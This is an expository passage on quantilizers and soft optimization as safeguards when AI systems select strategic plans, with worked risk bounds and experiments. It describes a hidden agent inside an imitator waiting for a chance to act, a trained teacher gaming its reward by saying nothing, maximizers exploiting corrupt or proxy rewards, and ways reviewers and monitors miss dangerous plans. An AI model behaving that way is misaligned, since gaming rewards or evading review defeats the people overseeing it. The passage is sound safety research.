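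Cohen and Hutter partly answer this, because one of the six arguments is about a hidden agent inside the imitator that behaves well during training and waits for a chance to act. In training, such an agent would do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that imitates people, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They don't claim that this reasoning is conclusive.

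For a quantilizer, the imitator's internal workings matter only if they change what it writes. They might do so when the task is unlike anything in the training data. Bensinger thinks nearly everything people want from an AI doing new scientific work is unlike its training data, and the same seems true of decisive plans.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also only about extinction. An accurate imitator would still sometimes propose wars and coups, as people do.

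### Staying close to a learned imitator

In 2024, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues also studied a system that maximizes a reward but must stay close, in KL divergence, to an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. They show that in a new situation the system can behave in ways no human ever would and still stay within a fairly small KL limit. The proof applies to the committees as follows.

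1. The imitator gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the committees well.
2. Take any program that has predicted well, and write a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. After the event, the second program does whatever gets a nearly maximal score.
3. If this change makes the program longer by Δ bits, its initial weight is at least 1/2^Δ of the original's. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change that ratio.
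4. When the event comes, the optimizer can behave as the second program predicts. This costs at most about Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues.

Δ depends mainly on how simply the event, the score and the target for the score can be described. Suppose the event is the first signing of a treaty on AI training, and Δ is 20. The imitator must then assign a probability of at least about one in a million to the committees turning into ruthless optimizers after the signing. An optimizer with a budget of 20 bits can make them behave that way every time.

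More data makes simple events less likely to be new, but this helps surprisingly little, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A quantilizer that draws a whole plan is better protected than this optimizer. With q = 0.01, it raises the one-in-a-million probability to at most about one in 10,000. But operators can no longer assume that c is as low for the imitator as for the committees, because even if the committees are perfectly harmless, the imitator is somewhat uncertain about what they would do next.

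A different measure of closeness can make things worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which is based on absolute differences between probabilities. If an optimizer may move 1 per cent of the total probability, it does best by moving that entire 1 per cent to the highest-scoring behaviour, even when it starts from a perfect imitation of people who would never behave that way.

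Their experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model released in 2023. A copy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher talking to a student, and the original model played the student. After each reply from the student, a second model measured how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, or word fragments. The teacher could depart from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

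With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the original model came at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the original model also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction with moderate success. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, so applying the same limit to more text didn't make it more effective.

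A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats would keep about one plan in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student in fewer than one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model meant to represent them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the high reward didn't make silence simple. But it does show a case where a limit on divergence failed to prevent simple, unlikely behaviour.

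The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the experts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models assign probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and zero to an action, the imitator uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with probability equal to the remainder.

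If the set includes an accurate model of the experts, the imitator never makes anything more likely than the experts do, so a quantilizer built on it would keep the original cost bound. However, the models will disagree most about unusual ideas, so the imitator may ask for help at the very steps that could make a plan decisive. In theory, these requests become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues are also reluctant to use a small group of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

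### Experts and models in the same war game

Lamparth and colleagues tested how well models imitate experts by giving both the same fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Teams advised the American president in two rounds. In the first, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had accidentally caused Chinese casualties. There were 21 possible actions in all.

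GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024, played the same game separately. A single model simulated the whole discussion of a six-person team, using backgrounds sampled from the real players. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each setup.

For about half of the actions, the models chose the action as often as the experts did, within statistical uncertainty. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models weren't closer to the experts. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o favored intelligence work and cyber operations.

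Matching the frequency of single actions is a fairly weak test for quantilizing, because the harm can come from a combination of actions. The two rounds give some evidence about combinations. Human teams that had acted to reduce tension in the first round were aggressive in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. So at least two of the models were noticeably worse at reproducing human restraint from one round to the next.

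The simulated discussions were also very unlike real ones. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They also described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist, and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the teams' actions. If the verification generator had this fault, prompting it with a thousand different committees might produce roughly the same plan each time.

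These results are now mostly of historical interest, because current models are much more capable. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold more realistic discussions, but were less confident that further training would remove the models' unpredictable strategic preferences. The fall from 16 matches to 9 suggests that operators shouldn't assume a more capable model is a more accurate imitator. Operators would need to repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use.

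### What further training does to the range of plans

Developers usually train a language model in two steps, which have different effects on the plans it can write. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this penalizes the model for giving a low probability to things people wrote, but much less for spreading a little probability over things no human would write. A pretrained model can therefore produce a very wide range of outputs, including some that aren't human-like at all.

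Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers people approve of, has roughly the opposite effect. It discourages outputs people dislike, but doesn't require the model to keep producing everything people might write. Outputs often become much less varied, which researchers call mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be good for safety, because a model that often writes things no human would say is a poor base for imitating people.

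The loss of variety can be serious for quantilizing. Suppose 1 committee plan in 1,000 contains an unusual idea that makes it decisive. If reviewers prefer conventional plans, further training may stop the model from writing such plans. Then c might fall, but d would fall to nearly zero, and no choice of q could recover the idea.

Narrower plans aren't always more human-like either. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations from their experiment. It rated the original Mixtral's teacher more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher 96 per cent of the time, and better 89 per cent of the time. Against the 10-nat teacher, the figures were 71 and 85 per cent. Here, reinforcement learning made the behaviour simpler and less like a real teacher's. The result depended on a crude reward, so a reward based on careful experts' ratings might do less damage.

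The most promising starting point is probably a pretrained model that developers train further to predict plans written by an expert panel, without rewarding it for high scores. The experts would spend their limited time showing the model what good planning looks like, and the model would supply the thousands of samples. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that even this kind of training may not preserve whatever made the pretrained model safe. The experts would also have to keep writing plans that the model hasn't seen, so that the operators could check whether it still plans as the experts do.

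## What if the worst plans are rare but ruinous?

The bound c/q holds for any scorer, but operators can use it only if they know c, the catastrophic share. If their estimate of c is ten times too low, so is the risk they calculate. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) favor quantilization in some ways but ask how anyone would estimate the expected error of the trusted distribution or choose an acceptable level of risk.

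The estimate is hardest to make when catastrophic plans are rare. Operators could read thousands of committee plans without finding one, and selection at a small q could still make the few that exist a serious danger.

### Estimating the catastrophic share

Suppose the operators draw n plans independently from the base distribution, judge each one without error, and find that none is catastrophic. If the true share of catastrophic plans in the distribution is c, the chance of this result is (1 − c)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when c is about 3/n, so the operators can say with 95 per cent confidence that c is below 3/n.

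Selection can multiply what remains of c by 1/q. To keep the risk after selection below r, the operators need 3/n to be at most r × q, so they must judge at least 3/(rq) plans. For a risk of 1 per cent, that is 3,000 plans at q = 0.1, 30,000 at q = 0.01 and 300,000 at q = 0.001. If an expert needed only an hour per plan, judging 300,000 would take about 150 years of full-time work. If the experts found one catastrophic plan, the upper limit on c would rise to about 4.7/n, and they would need to judge about 470,000 plans at q = 0.001.

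In a test that takes less work, the operators could have the scorer rank 300,000 plans and ask the experts to judge only the 300 in the top thousandth. If all of these are harmless, the risk after selection is below about 1 per cent, and the operators don't have to estimate c. But the result holds only for that scorer and that q. The top plans are also the ones most likely to look better than they are, so the experts' mistakes matter more than they would in a random sample.

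*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another shortcut, which estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. The method alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and corrects for how much more likely it was than the original to give each answer. Suppose an unsafe version of the plan generator writes catastrophic plans 1,000 times as often as the original. If 100 of its 10,000 plans are catastrophic, each of those 100 counts as a thousandth of a plan, and the estimate of c is 1 in 100,000. The operators have judged 10,000 plans instead of several hundred thousand.

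The saving depends on whether the unsafe version writes ruinous plans more often. It might write many more plans for sabotaging data centres without writing more treaties with a subtle flaw that leads to war. The sample would then contain few or none of the flawed treaties, and the estimate could easily miss them.

Another method searches for rare behaviour in stages. At each stage, the operator keeps the worst cases found so far, explores others like them, and tracks how rare the cases have become. Keeping the worst tenth five times, for instance, reaches cases as rare as 1 in 100,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of search to prompts that people might give a model. It found tail risk in all ten open-weight models it tested, and in two frontier models that it tested only for producing excessive output. Each round of the search revealed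 more severe behaviour. Such a search would work for strategic plans only if danger increased gradually between similar plans. If a single clause makes a harmless plan ruinous, there are no intermediate cases to guide the search towards it.

The same work defines risk for a combination of a model, a measure of harm and a distribution of prompts. Operators should likewise treat c as a property of the generator and the assignment together. If they reword the assignment, they need a new estimate of c.

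### Why a large sample can say little

The 3/n rule assumes that experts judge every plan correctly, but in practice they would have to judge plans without seeing them carried out. Suppose they fail to recognize half of the catastrophic plans. Finding none among n plans then shows only that c is below 6/n, so the operators need twice as many plans. If the experts miss nine in ten, the operators need ten times as many, or three million for q = 0.001. If the experts never recognize some kind of catastrophe, no sample is large enough.

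False alarms are also a problem at this scale. If experts wrongly flag one harmless plan in a thousand as catastrophic, they will flag about 300 harmless plans among the 300,000. If c is 1 in 100,000, only about three plans would be catastrophic, and someone would have to tell them apart from the false alarms.

A more basic difficulty is that plans can share a flaw whose seriousness depends on a fact nobody knows. Suppose 20 per cent of the committees' plans send inspectors into military data centres. The experts think there is a 95 per cent chance that every nuclear power would tolerate this and a 5 per cent chance that one would respond with force. The share of plans that are catastrophic is then either zero or 20 per cent. Reading another 100,000 plans won't settle which, because the uncertainty is about how a government would react, not how often the idea appears.

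In this example, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 or less has up to a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, because it may always choose such inspections if the scorer rates them highly, and they are ruinous in one case out of twenty. With q = 0.5 the risk is at most 2 per cent. The operators would learn far more by asking diplomats about the one doubtful reaction than by judging more plans. A sample is most informative when plans fail for many separate reasons, but ambitious plans for the same problem probably share several assumptions.

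### When costs have no clear limit

So far a plan has counted as either catastrophic or not, which treats a war that kills thousands the same as one that kills everyone. Taylor's bound of k/q accounts for the difference, because k is the average harm of an unselected plan. But if a few plans could do almost unlimited harm, k may be impossible to estimate or even infinite.

Suppose one plan in ten does 10 units of harm, one in a hundred does 100, one in a thousand does 1,000, and so on without end. Each group adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite. The operators would not see this in a sample. Among a thousand plans, they would typically find only the first three groups and calculate an average harm of about 3, and among a million plans they would calculate about 6. Each estimate would look reasonable, but k/q would be infinite for every q, including q = 1, so the bound would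 place no limit on expected harm.

Real harm may have a limit, since a plan can't kill more people than exist, but a limit that high barely helps with estimation. If one plan in a billion would kill all eight billion people, it adds eight deaths to the average. A sample of 300,000 plans would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of containing such a plan. If ordinary plans cause two deaths on average, the operators would almost certainly estimate k at about two when its true value is ten.

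Operators can avoid infinite averages by setting several thresholds for harm. They could separately estimate the share of plans that would kill more than a thousand people, more than a million, and everyone. Each share is at most 1, and selection can multiply it by at most 1/q. This gives a meaningful limit on the chance of each size of disaster, but the limits for the largest disasters are based on the fewest observations.

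The errors in the score can have a heavy tail too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that equals a plan's true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They show that when the error is heavy-tailed, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures average departure from the original model, can fail completely. A system can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the true value of its plans is no better than before.

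For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then affect one plan in a trillion. A system could raise the combined probability of these plans to 1 in 100,000, which adds at least 10 to the average score. The divergence is only about 0.0002 bits, because the system still behaves normally almost all the time. Raising the probability of errors above a billion to 1 in 100 million would add a similar amount with even less divergence.

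The trick requires making some plans ten million times more likely, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times more likely. That raises their probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, at which point they add about 0.0002 to the average score. Taylor's cost bound applies to overestimates as well as to harm, as long as the average overestimate in the base distribution is finite.

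However, a cap on the ratio doesn't ensure that the selected plans are good. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a rule that picks at random among the options scoring above a threshold. This rule is a quantilizer whose q is the share of options that qualify. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a much lighter tail, then the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. If extreme errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

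Suppose the scorer hugely overrates one plan in a thousand, regardless of its merit. These plans make up 1 per cent of the top tenth, 10 per cent of the top hundredth and all of the top thousandth. At q = 0.001, the operators would be choosing at random among the overrated plans, which are on average no better than the committees' plans as a whole.

This outcome is "catastrophic" only in that selection brings no benefit, since an average plan isn't necessarily harmful. It could be worse if the overrated plans were also the dangerous ones. Kwa and colleagues assume independence for their threshold results, but say this assumption seems to fail in practice.

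They also tested two reward models, the larger with about seven billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with extremely high scores. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring for scorers of short chat replies, but they are weak evidence about a scorer of strategic plans. The samples also cover the tail thinly, since only about 16 of the 16,000 chat sequences fall in the top thousandth.

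Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of the score prevents the problem they describe. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so a ceiling on scores instead limits how strongly it can select. If one plan in a hundred reaches the ceiling, those plans all tie, and a q below 0.01 selects no more strongly than q = 0.01 would.

### A score that is nearly right

An almost perfect score can still lead a maximizer to the worst outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two trains approaching a railway junction. An AI controls two switches, so there are four settings. People most want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn. A score that agrees with people about three settings but rates the crash highest will make a maximizer crash the trains every time.

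They prove that in a finite world, one such mistake is enough if people regard no outcome as perfect. If people do consider some outcomes perfect, the score must misjudge all of those as well. They also prove that in a world that varies continuously, some score passes the designers' test and still leads to the worst outcome, however small an error the designers tolerate and however rarely they allow a larger one. The proof builds such a score by adding a very thin spike to the true values where they are lowest.

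Cross and colleagues prove that such scores exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be good. Their theorems also concern optimization whose power grows without limit. They mention quantilizers as a possible way forward, and a calculation at a fixed q supports this. If the score badly misjudges a share β of the base distribution, a quantilizer picks one of those plans with probability at most β/q. When such plans are rare, β is small, so moderate selection rarely picks one.

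Quantilizing doesn't help much with two switches, because the crash is one setting in four and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 chooses it every time. With twenty switches there are about a million settings. If they are equally common in the base distribution and the score misjudges just one crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks that crash about once in 10,000 draws.

Softening gives less protection when the score is slightly wrong everywhere. Cross and colleagues also consider scores that include everything people care about but weigh it differently than people do. Their example is a restaurant AI that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. A scorer of verification plans might similarly count both coverage and the risk of war but give coverage too much weight. This would shift the whole ranking, so the top tenth of plans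 would already lean towards coverage, and a smaller q would make them lean further.

### Dangerous plans near the top of the ranking

The risk after selection is wc/q, where w is the share of catastrophic plans that score in the top fraction q. If scores are unrelated to danger, w equals q and the risk is c. In the worst case, w is 1 and the risk is c/q.

Catastrophic plans don't have to have the very highest scores to become much more common. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and the scores of catastrophic plans follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. This could happen if plans without a right of appeal against the inspectors were expected to allow faster verification. The results below are for c at 1 in 10,000.

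| q | Share of catastrophic plans in the top fraction (w) | Risk after selection | Worst case, c/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 14% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 4% | 100% |

At q = 0.001, catastrophic plans are about 140 times as common among the quantilizer's plans as among the committees' plans, even though 86 per cent of catastrophic plans score below the cutoff. The worst-case bound is nearly exact at q = 0.1 but far too pessimistic at q = 0.0001.

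Operators can estimate w without knowing c. They could collect 200 plans that experts agree would be disastrous, mix them with ordinary plans, and count how many of the 200 score in the top fraction. If 74 reached the top hundredth, w would be about 37 per cent. This test is easy to run and could show that a scorer favours dangerous plans. But it covers only dangers that experts recognize, and a plan whose danger nobody sees may well score higher.

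### When q is too large or too small

Choosing q is easiest when high-scoring plans are either sound and fairly common or ruinous and much rarer. Suppose 90 per cent of the committees' plans are mediocre and score 50, 9.9 per cent are sound and score 70, and 0.1 per cent are ruinous and score 90.

| q | Average score | Sound plans | Ruinous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 70.2 | 99% | 1% |
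| 0.01 | 72 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 90 | 0% | 100% |

The best q here is about 0.1. With a larger q, the quantilizer returns many mediocre plans, and with a much smaller q, it returns mostly or only ruinous ones. If the sound group didn't exist and only ruinous plans scored above 50, no q would help, and the operators would need a different scorer.

The average score keeps rising as q falls, so operators who watch only the score would see steady improvement. Demski and Garrabrant warn about this pattern. In their version, the operators choose an acceptable risk and use it to calculate the fraction to keep, so accepting more risk means a smaller q. Accepting more risk seems to improve performance until a "(possibly sudden) failure". They also point out that weak optimization may give no sign of where the score stops tracking what people want.

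Operators may see no ruinous plans before they lower q too far. At q = 0.01 one plan in ten is ruinous in this example, but there is about a 35 per cent chance that ten draws in a row would all be harmless. Encouraged by that record, the operators might lower q to 0.001, where every plan drawn would be ruinous. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* expects that people will always want to optimize a little more, because each step does little extra damage, and that they will notice the threshold only after crossing it.

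Some proposals fix a minimum score instead of a fraction. Benjamin Kolb's research proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* would draw from all behaviour whose total reward passes a chosen threshold. This is equivalent to quantilizing, but the fraction depends on the generator. If one plan in a hundred passes a threshold of 80 points, the highest selection ratio is 100. If the operators change the prompt and only one plan in 10,000 passes, the ratio can reach 10,000, although the threshold is still 80. Operators who prefer thresholds should keep checking what fraction of plans pass.

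### Cutting off the top

If the most dangerous plans score highest, one remedy is to exclude the top scorers. In the example with three groups, discarding the top thousandth and drawing from the rest of the top tenth would always return a sound plan. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of the top tenth. According to the reply, a lower band wouldn't help much in practice because it would usually contain bad options too.

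The bell-curve example mostly supports the reply. Drawing from the whole top hundredth gives a risk of about 0.37 per cent, and leaving out the top thousandth reduces this only to about 0.26 per cent. Trimming works well when the danger is concentrated in a small group at the top, but here the danger is spread over much of the ranking.

Trimming slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee. The band between the top thousandth and the top hundredth contains 0.9 per cent of the base distribution, so sampling from it can make a plan 111 times as likely, compared with 100 times when sampling from the whole top hundredth. Trimming can reduce the chance of success much more. If one plan in a thousand is decisive and the scorer ranks decisive plans first, discarding the top thousandth removes all of them.

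Operators who know how the scorer makes mistakes can do better by correcting the scores. Demski and Garrabrant give a case in which true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is wrong by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The true value is almost certainly 1.5 for a plan that scores 11.5, and 2 for one that scores −8. Correcting the scores therefore ranks the second plan above the first, despite its much lower raw score.

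An accurate correction of this kind makes softening unnecessary. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* says that maximizing expected value is always optimal for an agent whose beliefs about true value are well calibrated, but that the results can be very sensitive to the agent's initial assumptions. For decisive plans, these assumptions would concern the most extreme errors of a scorer that nobody has tested on such plans. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any set of assumptions can account for the faults of proposals that a search has optimized to look good under those assumptions.

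### Setting q from the scorer's accuracy

Operators could choose q by measuring how accurate the scorer is on ordinary plans, instead of estimating the plans' hidden harm. Gillen develops this approach in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. He objects to choosing q from an expected cost because people know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much.

In the simplest version, the operators measure the average difference between score and true value. If this average is at most k for plans drawn from the base distribution, it is at most k/q after selection, so the expected true value is again at least the expected score minus k/q.

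Guaranteeing a small error after selection requires a very accurate scorer. If a scorer is wrong by 2 points out of 100 on average over ordinary plans, its average error after selection could be as high as 20 points at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01, the limit would be 200 points, which is more than the whole scale. To guarantee an average error of at most 10 points at q = 0.001, the scorer would need an average error of at most 0.01 points on ordinary plans.

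Gillen's own method uses a scorer that gives a range of possible values for each plan, with probabilities. It works in four steps.

1. Test the scorer on plans whose true values are known, and measure how improbable it considered those values. This gives an upper limit B on the average surprise.
2. Add a constant C that makes the surprise non-negative for every plan. After selection, the average is then at most (B + C)/q.
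3. Consider every possible assignment of true values that respects this limit.
4. Choose the selection rule whose expected value is highest under the worst of these assignments.

The resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes cuts off the top of the ranking where the scorer's estimates are too uncertain. The scorer's uncertainty determines where to cut, which gives a principled reason for trimming. As the scorer becomes more accurate, the rule allows stronger selection. Gillen hopes operators will be less tempted to change a q that comes from a calculation than one they picked by hand.

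The limit B can be very loose. Gillen cites a program that recognizes handwritten digits, for which the theoretical limit on error was about 16 per cent and the real error was probably about 1.8 per cent. For his own toy example, he made up a limit more than ten times the actual error. A loose limit keeps the operators safe but makes q larger than necessary, which may put a decisive plan out of reach.

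The first step is the larger obstacle because nobody knows the true value of a plan to verify AI training worldwide, whereas programmers can check a digit against the right answer. Operators could use past arms-control agreements, but these don't come from the same distribution as the committees' new plans, and the guarantee requires that they do. If they use experts' opinions as the true values, the method measures only how well the scorer predicts those opinions.

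### What review adds

Reviewers will read the selected plan before anyone carries it out, and the bound can include their judgement. Suppose they accept a fraction *a* of the selected plans and a fraction *m* of the catastrophic ones, and the operators keep drawing plans until the reviewers accept one.

The probability that a selected plan is catastrophic is at most c/q. The probability that it is catastrophic and the reviewers accept it is therefore at most mc/q. Dividing by a, the share of all selected plans that they accept, shows that the probability that an accepted plan is catastrophic is at most mc/(qa).

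With c at 1 in 100,000 and q at 0.001, the risk before review is at most 1 per cent. If the reviewers accept 20 per cent of plans and let through 5 per cent of the catastrophic ones, the limit falls to 0.05 × 0.01/0.2, or 0.25 per cent. Review lowers the limit because the reviewers accept catastrophic plans a quarter as often as plans in general.

If m is larger than a, review raises the limit. Reviewers who miss only 5 per cent of the dangerous plans in a random sample might miss 40 per cent of those in the top thousandth, which have already scored well. The limit would then be 2 per cent, twice the limit without review.

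A second panel helps only if it notices problems that the first panel misses. Suppose it accepts half of the plans that the first panel passes, so that a falls to 10 per cent. If it catches 95 per cent of the remaining catastrophic plans, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.025 per cent. If it misses the same catastrophic plans as the first panel, the limit rises to 0.5 per cent, because it has removed only harmless plans. Operators can avoid this increase by drawing a single plan and giving up if the reviewers reject it. The risk is then at most mc/q, so review can't increase it, but the operators will usually have no plan.

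Operators can measure m by planting plans they know are disastrous. If the reviewers catch all of 60 planted plans, m is below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same 3/n rule. This could replace much of the work of estimating c, because the risk that an accepted plan is catastrophic is at most m/a, however many of the selected plans are catastrophic. If a is 20 per cent, showing that the risk is below 1 per cent requires showing that m is below 0.2 per cent, which takes about 1,500 planted plans instead of a sample of 300,000.

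The planted plans would have to be as hard to recognize as the real disastrous plans in the top fraction. Someone would need to write 1,500 disastrous plans that look as good as the best the committees can produce, with flaws as varied as those in the real plans. People can do this only for flaws they already understand, such as an inspectorate with too much power. The reviewers' success at catching those flaws is weak evidence of how many they would miss among flaws nobody has thought of.

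## What have experiments with softened selection found?

Researchers have mostly tested softened selection on small tasks where they can measure the true result of every choice. In a typical test, they give a system a flawed score, make it select increasingly hard on that score, and record when the true result starts to get worse. Nobody can measure the true result of a strategic plan this way, but the tests show how scorers that seem accurate can fail, and how much of the resulting loss a softer rule prevents.

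### Grids and simple games

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested quantilizing on a grid of 25 tiles. At every step, the agent moved or stayed where it was, and collected a reward. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and most others were worth 0.1. A single corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0.

An agent using Q-learning, a standard learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer explored the whole grid, picked a random tile whose apparent reward passed a threshold, and stayed there. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The quantilizer's range covers thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the last column shows the expected reward if each qualifying tile were equally likely to be picked.

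| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did about as well as an even draw with two or four goal tiles, but much worse with only one at the two higher thresholds. The averages also don't show the large differences between runs, which arose because each run ended on a single tile that was either good or worthless.

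Quantilizing helps here only if good tiles outnumber corrupt ones among those that look best. Everitt and colleagues prove that when corrupt states are rare and high rewards are common, the average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √β)² on a scale from 0 to 1, where β is the share of states that are corrupt. This is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. The proof requires at least half of the states to be worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth to be worth 0.9 or more, and so on. The test grid doesn't meet this condition, since most of its tiles are worth 0.1. A set of strategic plans probably doesn't either, because decisive plans may be rarer than plans that the scorer overrates.

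Everitt and colleagues also describe how random choice can fail. If many routes lead to the same corrupt state, a draw from the best-scoring routes only chooses between ways of reaching it. Their more general quantilizer therefore draws from options that get their rewards from different states. Similarly, if a hundred verification plans all score well because of one overrated idea, drawing one at random gives no protection against that idea. Operators could group the plans by the idea that earns the score, then draw a group before drawing a plan from it.

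In his 2019 experiments, Carey used recorded human play as the base distribution. Each of his three tasks had a proxy score that differed from the true one:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counts only the points.

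Carey ranked the human games by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction. He compared this quantilizer with a network that imitated all the games and with agents that maximized the proxy. The maximizers got high proxy scores but low true scores in all three tasks. The maximizer's hopper, for instance, leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two tasks. The method worked better in Hopper because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so the top hundredth contained better games to copy.

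Small samples may explain some of the weaker results. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper games, but only nine of the 901 Mountain Car games and four of the 380 pinball games. In describing his methods, Carey gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but his plot of the results shows values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. His one clear success is outside the stated range.

For plan selection, the comparison with imitation matters more, because operators can always take an unselected committee plan. A quantilizer that does no better than the committees therefore adds risk without any benefit.

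### Best-of-N with language models

Most of the later evidence comes from best-of-N and similar rules. The usual design goes back to Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who in 2022 used one reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained other reward models on its preferences, selected responses with those, and scored the selected responses with the first model. They found that under strong selection, true quality falls along a regular curve as the selected responses move away from the original model's.

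*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used problems with right and wrong answers instead. In one test, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school mathematics problems, and each of four reward models selected the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with an unselected answer. The last column is for a more cautious selection rule.

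| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose as N grew, then fell below its starting point. With the two largest, very strong selection still worked well, and caution made almost no difference. A good enough reward model can therefore make softening unnecessary, at least for school mathematics.

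The cautious rule ignores answers that score below a cutoff and makes each remaining answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting controls the strength of selection, so generating more answers doesn't make selection stronger. A quantilizer with a fixed q has the same advantage, because scoring more plans only helps the operators find the same top fraction more accurately.

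Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base distribution gives to good answers. They measure coverage with a coefficient that is larger when coverage is worse. If the operators' target is a random decisive plan, the coefficient is 1/d, or 1,000 when one plan in a thousand is decisive.

Raising N in best-of-N then reduces one source of loss but increases another, so more computing power doesn't solve the problem. A larger sample is more likely to contain a decisive plan, but it also contains more extreme scoring mistakes, and the loss from these grows in proportion to √N times the scorer's typical error.

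Other rules can do better than best-of-N, but for any rule there is a case in which it falls short of its target by a quarter of the typical error times the square root of the coefficient. If d is 1 in 1,000 and the typical error is 2 points out of 100, the shortfall is about 16 points. If decisive plans were a hundred times rarer, the scorer's typical error would have to be a tenth as large to keep the shortfall the same.

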